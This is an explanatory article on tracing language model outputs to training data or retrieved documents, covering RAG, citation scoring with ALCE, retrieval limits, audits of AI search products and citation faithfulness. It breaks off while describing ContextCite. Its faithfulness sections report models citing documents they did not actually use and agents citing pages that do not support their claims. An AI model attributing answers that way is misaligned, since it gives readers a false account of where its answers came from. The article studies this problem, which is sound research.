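# Parametric versus non-parametric attribution: tracing language model outputs to training data or to retrieved documents

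## What does it mean to attribute a model's output?

To attribute a language model's output is to link it to the documents it came from or to documents that support it. A large language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The facts in that text can come from the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers set during training, or from documents that a search system fetches while the model is answering. Weights are also called parameters, so researchers call what the weights hold parametric knowledge and what the documents bring in non-parametric knowledge. The sources shown by a chatbot or an AI search engine are nearly always fetched documents, so whatever came from the weights goes uncredited.

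### How a fact gets into the weights

Suppose an encyclopedia article in the training data says that a certain bridge opened in 1932. At every position in the article, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the weights very slightly to make "1932" more likely after the words "the bridge opened in". Training on many millions of other passages changes the same weights again. By the end, the model may complete the sentence correctly every time, but nothing records that this article contributed.

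A search engine keeps an index that maps words to the pages containing them. *Citation* (Huang and Chang, 2023), a position paper arguing that language models should credit their sources, attributes the difficulty of doing so to the lack of such an index. Training turns text into internal representations and keeps no clear mapping back to individual documents. The paper adds that many documents usually shape a single output, so even a complete record of training would often not identify one source.

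The weights are also too small to store the documents themselves. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model could predict them better than chance only by storing them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Other estimates, collected in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), range from 2 to 4. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights could hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. The figure from small models may not apply to large ones, but it would have to be too low by a factor of hundreds before the weights could hold the text. Models do memorize some passages word for word, but from most documents they keep at most a fact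 or a habit of phrasing, often one that other documents also contain.

### How retrieval puts documents in front of the model

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, adds the missing index. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A neural network, the document encoder, turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, and a second encoder did the same for each question. The encoders were trained so that the vectors of a question and a passage that answers it tend to have a large inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The retriever picks the few passages with the largest inner products. The generator, a language model with 400 million parameters, takes the question with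 one of these passages attached and writes an answer.

In one version of the original system the generator scored an answer against each passage separately, and the system averaged the scores, giving more say to passages that the retriever ranked higher. For a question *x*, an answer *y* and retrieved passages *z*:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Here *p*(*z* | *x*) is the retriever's score for a passage, converted to a probability, and *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that the generator gives to the answer after reading that passage. Later systems mostly skip the averaging and put the top passages into the prompt together. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, that neither approach produces citations by itself. A designer has to add them, commonly by instructing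 the model to mark each claim with the number of the passage it is based on.

A model that retrieves documents still uses its weights throughout generation. On a standard set of search questions, the system that Lewis and colleagues built correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Clues in the passages may explain some of these correct answers, and the weights presumably supplied the rest. Both sources can contribute to a single book title. When the system wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, the word "Sun" depended heavily on one passage, which mentioned *The Sun Also Rises*. After that word, no passage mattered more than another for the rest of the title. The generator also completed the title when the researchers gave it the opening words and no passages.

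### Parametric and non-parametric attribution

Lewis and colleagues called a model's weights "parametric memory" and the document index "non-parametric memory". Huang and Chang applied these terms to citation. Non-parametric attribution links an output to documents supplied from outside the weights, usually by a search. Parametric attribution links an output to the training documents it came from.

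In non-parametric attribution, a system can search for sources before or after the model writes. In what Huang and Chang call pre-hoc citation, the system retrieves documents first, as in RAG. In post-hoc citation, the model writes its answer without the cited document in its context, and the system then searches for something to cite. Huang and Chang could say less about parametric attribution in 2023. They suggested adding source tags to training text in the hope that the model would retain them, and pointed to one early attempt, which was limited to academic references and often inaccurate.

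Other surveys make the same distinction in different terms. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) separates "pre-training data" from "out-of-model knowledge", and *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) separates "training data sourcing" from "external data sourcing".

"Non-parametric" has a different meaning in statistics, where it describes methods that do not assume a particular family of probability distributions, or models whose size grows with the data. A document index does grow with the data. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) measured one kind of index, passages included, and found that it consistently took up 3.5 to 3.7 bytes per token of stored text, whereas a model's weights take up the same space regardless of how much text it was trained on. This is the only resemblance between the two meanings, and it can mislead.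 *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) traces computer-generated images to similar images in the training set without using the model's parameters. In Huang and Chang's terms, that would be *parametric* attribution, because the sources it identifies are training data.

### Support and influence

Attributing a model's answer to a document can mean that the document supports the answer or that it helped produce it. Knowing whether the document was in the training set or in the prompt doesn't settle which of these is true. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) found that two research communities were using "attribution" for these different relationships, and defined each one.

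Corroborative attribution identifies documents that support a model's claims. A document supports a claim if a reader could confirm the claim from it, because the claim repeats its words, paraphrases it, or follows from it. The model need not have been trained on the document or given it as input. The same documents would support the same sentence if a different model had written it.

Contributive attribution concerns which training documents influenced an output. A document *s* in a training collection *D* influenced a model's answer if a second model, trained on *D* without *s*, would give a different answer or assign the original answer a lower probability. In an example from Worledge and colleagues, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If the model trained without *s* answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the answer has lost content, so *s* contributed. If it answers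 "3,475,000 meters", only the wording has changed, so *s* made no difference on a test of meaning. Most existing methods would miss this distinction and could rank *s* as influential in both cases, because they measure the change in the probability of the exact words.

A training document can support an answer without having affected it, and a retrieved page can influence an answer just as a training document can. The distinction between parametric and non-parametric attribution is therefore separate from the one between influence and support, although Worledge and colleagues read Huang and Chang roughly as pairing parametric attribution with influence and non-parametric attribution with support. Worledge and colleagues reserve "contributive" for training sources, but we can also ask whether an answer would change if a page were missing from the prompt. Testing this takes far less computation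 for a page in the prompt, because we only have to delete the page and run the model again, whereas deleting a training document requires retraining the model.

Current work still blurs the distinction between documents that shaped an answer and documents that support it. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) has "training data attribution" in its subtitle and trains its models on the collection it searches, but its task is to rank the documents that best support a response. A method could do well on this task by finding supporting evidence, whether or not that evidence had shaped the model's answer.

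### One question, two documents

Someone asks the model when the bridge opened. The model learned the year from the encyclopedia article, and the search system fetches a tourist page about the bridge that gives the same year. The model answers "1932" and cites the tourist page.

| | Encyclopedia article | Tourist page |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model met it | In training | In the prompt |
| Which attribution names it | Parametric | Non-parametric |
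| Does it support "1932"? | Yes | Yes |
| How to test its influence | Train without it, ask again | Remove it from the prompt, ask again |

Both attributions can be right. The reader can check the date on the tourist page, and the model learned it from the encyclopedia article. The page is enough for someone planning a visit, but someone who wants to know whose work the model draws on, or how an error got into the model, needs the article.

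The answer doesn't show which document it came from. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a general limit: when memory and the retrieved text agree, copying from the page and recalling from the weights can produce the same words, so inspecting the words can't separate them. The what-if test also runs into trouble, because either document is enough to produce the answer. The model would still answer 1932 from its weights if the tourist page were removed, and from the page if it had been trained without the article. A test that looks only at whether the answer changes would therefore find that neither document had any influence, though a test that looks at probabilities might pick up a small drop.

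One way to tell which source a model used is to make the two disagree. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced dates in retrieved passages with false ones and asked the question again. In the bridge case, the tourist page would now give some other year, and a model that still answered "1932" would be answering from memory. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of classifiable claims came from memory. This shows which source a model relies on when the two conflict, but its reliance on each could be different when they agree.

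### Where the research has gone

Most work on citing sources has studied non-parametric attribution. Schreieder and colleagues searched nine literature databases in February 2025, screened 805 papers and kept 134. Of these, 126 take a non-parametric approach and 25 a parametric one, with some papers taking both. In 73 of the non-parametric papers, the system retrieves documents before the model writes. In 22 it searches afterwards, and in most of the others it uses documents that the user supplies.

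In 18 of the 25 parametric papers, the researchers left the model unmodified and tested how well it attributes its answers unaided, for example by asking it for references. In only seven did they try to improve attribution, four by working on the training data and three by working on the model's architecture or training objective. The category also covers more than tracing an output to its training documents. A model that names a book from memory counts as parametric here whether or not the book was in its training data, because the name came from the weights. The two annotators checked their agreement on a sample of 30 papers that included no parametric ones, which leaves a small gap in the quality control.

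The number of papers per year in the survey rose from 28 in 2023 to 96 in 2024, but nearly all of that growth was in non-parametric attribution, and parametric papers appeared only occasionally. Schreieder and colleagues call parametric attribution "largely underexplored" and would like to see the two approaches combined.

That seems fair for research on citation, at least up to early 2025, but it overstates the imbalance for attribution in general because of how the survey's papers were selected. The search required "citation", "attribution" or "quote" in the title or abstract, next to a term for large language models. The reviewers then kept only studies that deliberately build references to evidence into the text a model generates. Much of the work on influence instead takes a finished output and calculates which training examples made the model more likely to produce it. No reference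 appears in the text, so the survey excludes this work even when "attribution" is in the title. This field is called training data attribution, and it is not small. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares 12 methods from four families, including methods that use the gradients from training, compare the model's internal states, or just look for overlapping words.

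## How does retrieval quality limit citation of retrieved documents?

A system that cites retrieved documents cannot cite one that its search did not return. Even if the language model uses the retrieved documents perfectly, it may have nothing to cite for some of what it writes. How often this happens depends on how good the search is and when it runs.

### Four arrangements of searching and writing

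Most systems retrieve documents before writing the answer, as in RAG, so they can search using only the question. This is a weakness because a question about why a bridge closed, for example, may share hardly any words with the engineering report that explains the closure.

Other systems write the answer first and then look for a document to match each claim. A claim such as "the bridge opened in 1932" makes a much more specific query because it states what a supporting page has to contain. But the model generates the claim before any evidence is retrieved. Some of these systems then revise the answer to fit what the search finds.

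A model that retrieves while writing determines when it needs evidence. It issues a query, reads the results and continues, perhaps with a new query that it could not have formed at the start. Only 4% of the non-parametric papers that Schreieder and colleagues surveyed took this approach. The deep-research agents that AI companies now sell work similarly, searching repeatedly, often dozens of times, before delivering a report.

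In the remaining arrangement, which accounts for 20% of the papers, the user supplies the documents. A lawyer might paste in a contract and ask for a summary that cites its clauses. The system doesn't search for documents, so retrieval can't fail, but the user may have left out a relevant page.

### Scoring citations with an entailment model

Comparing these arrangements requires a way to score citations without a person reading every source. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores citations with an entailment model. This is a neural network that takes two texts and outputs 1 if the second follows from the first, and 0 otherwise.

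ALCE usually treats each sentence of an answer as one statement. A statement scores 1 for citation recall if it cites at least one passage and the cited passages, joined together, entail it. The answer's citation recall is the average of its statements' scores.

Citation precision is an average over citations. A citation scores 1 if its statement scored 1 for recall and the citation is not "irrelevant". ALCE counts a citation as irrelevant if the passage does not entail the statement by itself and the statement's other passages entail it without help. Writing *φ* for the entailment model's output, *s* for the statement, *C* for the passages it cites and *c* for one of them, the passage *c* is irrelevant when

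$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\},\, s) = 1$$

Here is an invented answer with three claims:

| Claim | Cited passages | Contents of the passages | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932. | 1 | Passage 1 gives the opening year and mentions the trains that cross the bridge. | 1 | 1 |
| It carries trains and cars. | 1, 2, 3 | Passage 2 mentions the cars. Passage 3 describes the lighting. | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
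| It took eight years to build. | 4 | Passage 4 gives only the cost of construction. | 0 | 0 |

Two of the three claims have full support, so citation recall is 67%. Three of the five citations score 1, so citation precision is 60%. Passage 1 doesn't fully support the claim about trains and cars by itself, but it counts because without it nothing would support the part about trains. Removing passage 3 would not weaken the support for the claim.

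These rules can deny credit to a useful citation. If passage 2 had mentioned trains as well as cars, passage 1 would have scored 0 for the same claim, though a reader might well want both. *ALiiCE* (2024) works through a similar case and avoids the problem by scoring each part of a sentence separately. ALCE also gives no credit to a passage that supports half of an otherwise unsupported sentence. Pang and colleagues describe a proposal to replace the entailment model with a large language model as judge, as the most recent audits do.

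Gao and colleagues compared the judgments of ALCE's entailment model with those of human annotators and found that they matched 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% of the time for precision. Many of the errors cancel out in the averages. For one ChatGPT system, for example, citation recall was 74.7% according to human annotators and 75.3% as measured by ALCE.

Neither score measures whether an answer is true or complete. A system that copies out the top passage and cites it gets almost perfect citation scores, so ALCE measures correctness separately, by comparing the answer with a reference. Gao and colleagues used it to test three of the four arrangements with a 2023 version of ChatGPT. One set of questions, ASQA, consists of factual questions with more than one reading. Another, ELI5, collects "how" and "why" questions from a Reddit forum. All figures are percentages:

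| Arrangement | ASQA correctness | ASQA citation recall | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve, then write | 40.4 | 73.6 | 12.0 | 51.1 |
| Retrieve while writing | 32.4 | 58.3 | 13.4 | 45.6 |
| Write, then retrieve | 38.3 | 26.7 | 18.6 | 15.5 |

Writing the answer first and then searching for passages to cite gave answers that were about as correct as those from retrieving first, or better, but the citations were far worse. Gao and colleagues read the outputs and found that the model often wrote something true that did not resemble any retrieved passage, so the search could not find a close match. The result for retrieving while writing is weak evidence about current agents, because the model could search only the 100 passages already retrieved for the question, and each passage was removed from the prompt after one step.

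### A ceiling on proper citation

Suppose that a complete answer to some question contains 100 claims. The search finds a supporting document for 70 of them, and the model cites that document correctly 90% of the time. Then at most 63 claims end up with a proper citation:

$$P(\text{properly cited}) = P(\text{found}) \times P(\text{cited correctly} \mid \text{found}) = 0.70 \times 0.90 = 0.63$$

These figures are hypothetical. A model that never made a citation error would still cite only 70 claims correctly. If the search found documents for 80 claims, the model would cite 72 correctly, even at its current error rate.

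Retrieval quality limits how much of a complete answer a model can support with retrieved documents. However, a model can leave out claims it has no document for, and its citation scores will then overstate the quality of its retrieval. This happened in the ASQA test. The five passages in the prompt contained only 56.8% of the expected answers, yet 73.6% of the statements ChatGPT wrote were fully supported. The gaps in retrieval showed up instead in correctness, which was 40.4%. Citation scores therefore need to be read alongside a measure of what the answers omitted.

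### When the index lacks the document

The simplest reason a search fails is that the document isn't in the collection. ALCE's copy of Wikipedia dates from December 20, 2018, so no retriever could find an article in it about a later event. On the live web, publishers block crawlers or charge for access, and pages disappear.

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to build a fixed document collection for an existing test, BrowseComp, but could not collect complete evidence for many of its questions, even though they had the answers. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that are very hard to research but have short, checkable answers. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked for web pages that supported every clue. They dropped 124 questions because o3 gave no usable evidence, and another 137 because at least one page could not be downloaded,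 in some cases because o3 had invented the address. Human annotators then checked the rest, searching for at least 20 minutes where evidence was lacking. Another 175 questions were dropped at this stage, most often because the evidence was still incomplete, which left 830.

About a third of the questions dropped out even though the answer was known in advance. This suggests that a full set of accessible sources is hard to assemble even for someone who knows what to look for. The figure doesn't measure the share of knowledge missing from the web, because some questions were dropped for formatting errors or because they were faulty.

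A document can also be in the index without its relevant part reaching the model. To save money, Chen and colleagues showed models only the first 512 tokens of each document. For 13.5% of the questions, none of these excerpts contained the answer. When they gave GPT-4.1 a tool for opening whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

### When the retriever misses it

Most embedding models, the networks that turn text into vectors, still use one vector for each passage and one for the question, as in the original RAG system. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that this design limits which combinations of documents a search can return.

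Take *n* documents, each represented by a vector of length 1 in *d* dimensions, meaning that it is a list of *d* numbers. Suppose we want every possible set of *k* documents to be the top result for some query, with each document in the set scoring at least 2*γ* above every document outside it. Weller and colleagues showed that this requires

$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log (1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

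The left-hand side of the first inequality is the number of different sets of *k* documents. Each set needs its own query vector, and the required gap in scores forces any two of these vectors to lie at least 2*γ* apart. Balls of radius *γ* around the query vectors therefore don't overlap. They all fit inside one large ball of radius 1 + *γ*, whose volume is (1 + 1/*γ*)<sup>*d*</sup> times that of a small ball, so there can be at most (1 + 1/*γ*)<sup>*d*</sup> query vectors and at most that many sets.

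With *γ* at 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, an index of 10 billion documents needs at least 90 dimensions to return every possible set of 10 documents, 809 for every set of 100, and 7,137 for every set of 1,000. Most web-scale search uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096. The theorem alone therefore doesn't rule out accurate retrieval for a citation system that fetches five or ten passages.

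In practice, embeddings need more dimensions than the theorem's lower bound. Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly by gradient descent, without using any text, until every pair of documents was the top result for some query. Twelve dimensions were enough for 46 documents, whereas the theorem's bound is three. Extrapolating from tests with at most 45 dimensions suggests that 4,096 dimensions could handle pairs from about 250 million documents, fewer than a web index holds. However, a failed optimization doesn't prove that no solution exists, and an appendix to the paper describes a construction that needs very few dimensions if the scores can be arbitrarily close together. Still, real embedding models have a harder task, because they must produce good vectors for text they have never seen.

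To test real models, the researchers built a dataset called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing what a made-up person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?". Each query has exactly two correct documents, and the queries cover nearly every pair from a group of 46 documents. The best embedding model, Promptriever, placed only 18.9% of the correct documents among its top 100 results. Google's Gemini embeddings reached 10.0% and the Qwen3 embeddings 4.8%. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, reached 93.6%.

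These results are surprisingly poor for such an easy task, and the limit on dimensions can't explain most of them. When Weller and colleagues cut the collection down to the 46 documents, for which 12 dimensions suffice, models with up to 4,096 dimensions still failed to rank both correct documents first for many queries. The best model had a recall of 54.3% in its top two results. Training a model on similar examples hardly helped. Something about how these models learn to turn text into vectors must also be at fault, but the paper doesn't identify it.

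The alternatives to single-vector embedding models also have problems. When the researchers replaced words in the 46 documents with synonyms ("spectacles" for "glasses"), BM25's score fell by more than 89% and it did worse than most of the embedding models. A model that keeps several vectors per document scored 54.8% on the full dataset, well above any single-vector model but well below BM25. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when it read the 46 documents directly. But a language model can't read a whole web index for every question, so it can only reorder a shortlist from a faster search.

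LIMIT is an artificial test, and few people search for strangers who like a particular thing. The closest parallel in citation is probably a claim supported only by a passing detail on a page about something else.

### The same documents with a different retriever

BrowseComp-Plus measures what a weak retriever does to citations. Its 100,195 documents include the verified evidence for every question, on average 6.1 documents each, along with many that look relevant and aren't. Because the collection never changes, Chen and colleagues could swap the retriever and keep everything else the same. They compared BM25 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding model. In this test, citation precision is the share of cited documents that annotators had marked as evidence, and citation recall is the share of the evidence that the answer cited. All figures are percentages:

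| Model | Retriever | Correct answers | Evidence retrieved | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | BM25 | 55.9 | 61.7 | 71.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 70.1 | 79.0 | 83.4 | 62.3 |
| o3 | BM25 | 49.3 | 56.6 | 86.7 | 51.0 |
| o3 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 63.5 | 73.2 | 91.8 | 56.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | BM25 | 15.5 | 23.0 | 35.1 | 22.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 36.1 | 50.8 | 58.9 | 42.6 |

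These models are from 2025, and newer ones would presumably do better with either retriever. The important comparison is between the two rows in each pair. BM25 did well on LIMIT but is the worse choice here, probably because BrowseComp questions describe their answers indirectly and share few words with the evidence.

A better retriever raised citation precision as well as recall, although the ceiling calculation treated search quality and citation accuracy as independent. A model seems more likely to cite something that isn't evidence when it receives poor documents, so bad retrieval reduces citation quality more than the calculation implies.

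Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence for each question, so that it didn't have to search. It answered 93.5% correctly, compared with 35.4% when it searched with the embedding model and 14.6% with BM25. Search failures therefore account for most of its errors, although the test was also easier because it left out the irrelevant documents.

### When passages distract or disagree

Irrelevant passages can make a model's answers worse. In the ALCE tests on ELI5, ChatGPT covered more of the reference answer with no passages (18.6%) than with five (12.0%). Gao and colleagues read the answers and found that models given passages were easily distracted by irrelevant ones. Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that the right one is included, but it also adds more of the wrong ones. ChatGPT's correctness on ASQA stopped improving after the first passage, and its citation quality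 stopped improving after the third. GPT-4 benefited more from additional passages, with its citation recall rising from 68.5% with five passages to 73.0% with 20.

Relevant passages can also contradict each other. Suppose the search returns a tourist page that dates the bridge to 1932 and a local history site that dates it to 1931. The model could cite a source for either year. ALCE would give full marks to "1931" with a citation to the history site, because its entailment model checks a statement only against the passages it cites. Sometimes the conflict is only apparent. One ASQA question asks when the US broke away from England, and a good answer gives both the declaration of July 1776 and the peace treaty of September 1783, each with its own source. But when two sources really disagree, someone has to judge which is more reliable, and citation precision and recall don't measure whether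 that judgment is right.

### Audits of AI search and deep research

The products people use combine all these sources of error. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) audited the summaries that Google places above its search results. They ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026, split the summaries into 98,020 claims, and checked each claim against the pages cited for it. They found no support for 11.0% of the claims. About 4% of all claims conflicted with the cited page, and another 7% weren't addressed in the text the researchers could download, though some of these may have had support in text they couldn't download. Summaries that cited more credible sites were not noticeably more faithful to them, so better sources alone would not fix the errors.

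Deep-research agents did much worse. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on 130 queries, then fetched each cited page. For 12 of the models, more than 94% of links worked, and for every frontier model, more than 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the share of citations whose page supported the specific facts ranged from 24% for an open-source model to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.4 at 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 49%. A reader who clicks a link and glances at the headline would miss most of these failures.

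The audit's rules probably make the agents look somewhat worse than they are. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not meant to cover. The judge, a language model that the researchers calibrated by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, also failed any claim it was uncertain about.

How an audit treats partial support can matter even more. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to existing papers or records that three models gave when answering biomedical research questions. The cited work fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in 46.7%, and the rest of the citations pointed to the wrong paper. An auditor could report a success rate of 37% or 84% from the same data, depending on whether partial support counts. The 11% failure rate for AI Overviews therefore can't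 be compared directly with the much higher rates for deep research, since one audit scored small individual claims and the other scored whole sentences.

It is hard to say how much citation has improved. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) mentions an earlier audit of generative search engines in which only 51.5% of cited statements had full support. The AI Overviews figure is far better, but it was measured on a different product with a different method.

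Good citations also don't guarantee correct answers. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) scored AI Overviews on medical questions against physicians' rubrics and found no relation between an overview's accuracy and how well the cited pages supported it. Overviews that cited nothing scored about as well as those with citations. One explanation in the paper is that the answers come mainly from the model's weights, in which case the system may be citing documents it did not use.

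### How far repeated search raises the ceiling

The ceiling calculation assumes a single search. An agent can search again with different words, follow up a name it has just found, and continue until it has what it needs. BrowseComp-Plus allows an estimate of how much repeated searching helps.

When Chen and colleagues ran one search with the full question and the better retriever, the top five documents contained 14.5% of the evidence. GPT-5, using the same retriever and seeing five documents at a time, made an average of 21.7 searches per question and retrieved 79.0%. Part of that gain comes from seeing more documents, at most about 109 per question. A single search that returned 100 documents would have found 47.7% of the evidence. The remaining gain of about 31 points comes from writing better queries as the search went on. The gap is larger with BM25, where GPT-5 retrieved 61.7% of the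 evidence after 23 searches, compared with 4.7% in the top 100 documents of a single search.

GPT-5 cited 62.3% of the evidence, which was roughly four-fifths of the evidence it had retrieved. A system limited to the five documents from one search could not have cited more than 14.5%, even if it cited all the evidence it retrieved. On hard questions like these, repeated search raises the maximum share a system can cite by about 64 percentage points.

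The model has to use its search tools to benefit from them. Qwen3-32B had the same tools but searched less than once per question on average and retrieved 7.8% of the evidence. OpenAI's smaller open model, gpt-oss-20B, retrieved 17.4% at low reasoning effort, with about two searches per question, and 49.3% at high effort, with about 24. Research on agents may eventually do without the embedding index too. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), agents search the BrowseComp-Plus documents with ordinary terminal tools.

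However, more searching can make citations less accurate. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, which include searches, from 2 to 150. The share of GPT-5.4's citations that passed the fact check fell from 79% to 17%, with most of the drop between 2 and 30 calls. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. Throughout, the links still worked and the cited pages were still on topic. They attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model that has read more pages more easily attaches a fact to the wrong one.

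That may be right, but the test doesn't rule out other explanations. An agent that searches more may write a longer report with more specific claims, which are harder to support. The number of good citations could also have risen even as their share fell. The paper gives percentages for each setting but not the number of citations, so a few bad reports could have shifted the percentages a lot.

More searching went with better results on BrowseComp-Plus, but that benchmark asks for one short answer and a handful of citations. A research report contains many separate claims, and the model has to keep track of which page each one came from. Repeated search clearly helps a model find the evidence, but citing it correctly in a long report is a separate problem that remains unsolved, judging by the 2026 figures.

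### Finding support without finding the origin

A system that writes first and retrieves afterwards can't tell which documents, if any, the model learned a claim from, because the search only compares the claim's wording with the wording of the documents. If ten pages give the year a bridge opened, the system will pick the one with the most similar wording, which may be a tourist page that the model never saw in training. A better retriever would find more of the ten pages but would have the same limitation.

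ALCE would give the tourist page a perfect score, which is most problematic when the claim is wrong. Searching for text that matches a false claim tends to bring up pages that repeat the mistake and so seem to confirm it. Other language models may have written some of these pages. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines and ran the cited pages through a detection tool, which classified about 16% of the unique sources as AI-generated.

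News articles have a similar problem with copies. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* tested the tools on articles from 20 publishers and found that they cited syndicated and copied versions of stories. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that in the same study Perplexity often cited republished versions of Texas Tribune articles instead of the originals. A faithful copy supports the same sentences as the original, so a test of support doesn't distinguish them, but citing the copy credits a site that did none of the reporting.

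The tools in that test are search products, so access to retrieved pages doesn't guarantee that a citation leads to the original source of a story. When a system retrieves pages before the model writes, the cited page is in the prompt and could have shaped the answer. A page that the system finds afterwards could have shaped it only if the page was also in the training data.

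## Do models use the documents they cite?

Even when a cited page was in the prompt, the model may not have used it. In the bridge example, it could produce "1932" from its training data, then cite the tourist page because that page gives the same year. The citation would be correct, but it wouldn't show where the answer came from.

### Correct citations that are not faithful

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for a faithful citation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. The document must be among those the system retrieved, it must support the claim, and it must have had a causal effect on the claim. When a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that agrees, they call this post-rationalization.

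In their example, someone asks for the capital of Germany. One retrieved document states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. Citing the first document is faithful if the model took the answer from it. But a model that had already learned the answer in training can cite the same document just because it agrees. If the model is only matching the word "Berlin", it may also cite the nightlife document, which is a visible mistake.

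### Planting an answer in an unrelated document

Wallat and colleagues built their test around this kind of mistake. They used Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained specifically for RAG, and 1,444 real questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset. The model received five Wikipedia passages per question and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again.

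For the question of who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, for example, they added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model again named Carl Weathers, and cited the Nixon passage alongside the two documents it had cited before. The researchers counted only cases in which the same phrase reappeared in the new answer, which was 63% to 70% of them:

| Document that received the phrase | Cases counted | Planted document cited |
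|---|---|---|
| Random document from another question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Retrieved document that the model judged relevant but had not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Retrieved document that the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The paper's abstract summarizes this result as "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", which overstates it. The 57% is the share of planted documents that the model cited in a test designed to provoke the error. The test didn't measure how often the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. The 12% for random documents is also easier to interpret, because a passage about the *Rocky* films that ends with "Carl Weathers" looks much more like evidence than a passage about Nixon does.

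The test also doesn't establish that the answers came from memory. The model may have read the actor's name in one of the other two documents and then added the Nixon passage because the words matched. A follow-up experiment suggests this. When the planted document was the only one in the prompt, the model reproduced the phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when it had documents it had originally cited. Wallat and colleagues take the gap as evidence that the planted documents lacked the claim. But the low figure also counts against the view that most of these answers came from memory, because a model that had memorized the answer should often have been able to give it whatever was in the prompt. It may, however, have declined to answer without evidence or worded the answer differently.

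The test does show that the model sometimes chooses citations by matching words. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) found a similar pattern inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the output. The model's decision to attach a citation relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the document and the answer mention the same entity. According to Abbas and colleagues, who summarize this work, the citing process runs in parallel to the answering process. If so, a model could get its answer from one document and cite another.

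It is unclear how common this is in current search agents. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), which repeats the planting test with a control that the original lacked, notes that the papers introducing three open search agents report answer quality but not how many citations are faithful.

### Attribution by removal

Another approach is to ignore the model's own citations and measure how removing parts of the prompt affects its answer. The best-known method of this kind is *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024).

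ContextCite first splits the retrieved text into sentences. It then deletes a random selection of them, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half, and calculates how likely the model is to give its original answer from what remains. After repeating this, typically 32 times, it fits a simple model to the results:

$$\log \frac{p(v)}{1 - p(v)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

Here *v*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if sentence *i* is still in the prompt and 0 if it isn't, *d* is the number of sentences, and *p*(*v*) is the probability of the original answer. The left-hand side, called the logit, stretches probabilities near 0 and 1 so that a straight-line model can fit them. The weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the score of sentence *i*, and *b* is a constant. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many to exactly zero.

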